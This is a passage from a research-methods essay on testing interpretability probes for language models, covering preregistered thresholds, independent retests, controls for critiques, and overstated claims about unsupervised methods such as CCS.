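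Noël frankly describes a case that shows why such conditions should be set in advance. To test whether the framing determines the trend with model size, Noël had planned to require that the trend's sign agree across two halves of the test prompts at least 75% of the time, but it agreed only 70% of the time. Noël then looked only at the quarter of framings with the steepest trends, raised the threshold to 90%, and got 98%, which reversed the verdict on the same data. Noël later dropped the new rule and based the conclusion on a different measure, with its original threshold. A researcher can make such a change in good faith, because looking only at steep trends is easy to justify.

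Outsiders should retest with data they collected and labelled themselves, since a second test on the original data would repeat any mistakes in it. If the model is proprietary, its developer can run the probe on the outsiders' inputs and return the scores. The team should also publish retests that the probe passes, because a record of only failures would make the probe look worse than it is.

### Critiques need controls too

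A critic has as many choices as the original researcher, and can search for a prompt that makes the probe fail just as the researcher can search for a layer where it does well. In the stress tests on deceptive answers in different styles, for instance, much of the apparent collapse in the probe's performance disappeared at another layer. A critic who tries 20 kinds of input and reports only the worst result should say so.

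A critic also needs to show that the test could have come out the other way. Once Sahoo and colleagues had subtracted the data source from the activations, the new probe would have scored at chance whatever the model represented. Farquhar and colleagues ran a better test. They compared prompts that differed only in the inserted text, used 50 random starts for each method, and trained a probe with labels to confirm that the answer was still decodable. Without that last control, they could not have ruled out that the inserted opinion had disrupted the model's representation of the review, leaving the unsupervised methods nothing to find.

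Recommendations from a critique deserve the same scrutiny. An early version of Noël's paper advised researchers to leave out the first and last layers when searching for the best one. Noël then tested the advice on framings that hadn't been used to develop it. The effect on how reliably the score distinguishes models was somewhere between −0.283 and +0.244, so the advice might have helped or harmed, and Noël withdrew it.

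Critics can also overstate their conclusions. Farquhar and colleagues write that existing unsupervised methods "do not discover knowledge", but in their own experiments the methods gave accurate answers with ordinary prompts, and two of the three were mostly unaffected by Alice's unstated opinion. On a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear effect. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a user without labels can't tell whether these methods have found the truth or something else.

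One failure on one model refutes a claim that a method always works, but it doesn't show that the method usually fails or that it fails on other models. To show that, a critic needs failures across several models and implementations, or an argument that doesn't depend on the model. The proof about the CCS loss is such an argument, and it shows that a low loss isn't sufficient evidence of knowledge in any model. Only experiments on ordinary data can show how often the method fails in practice.
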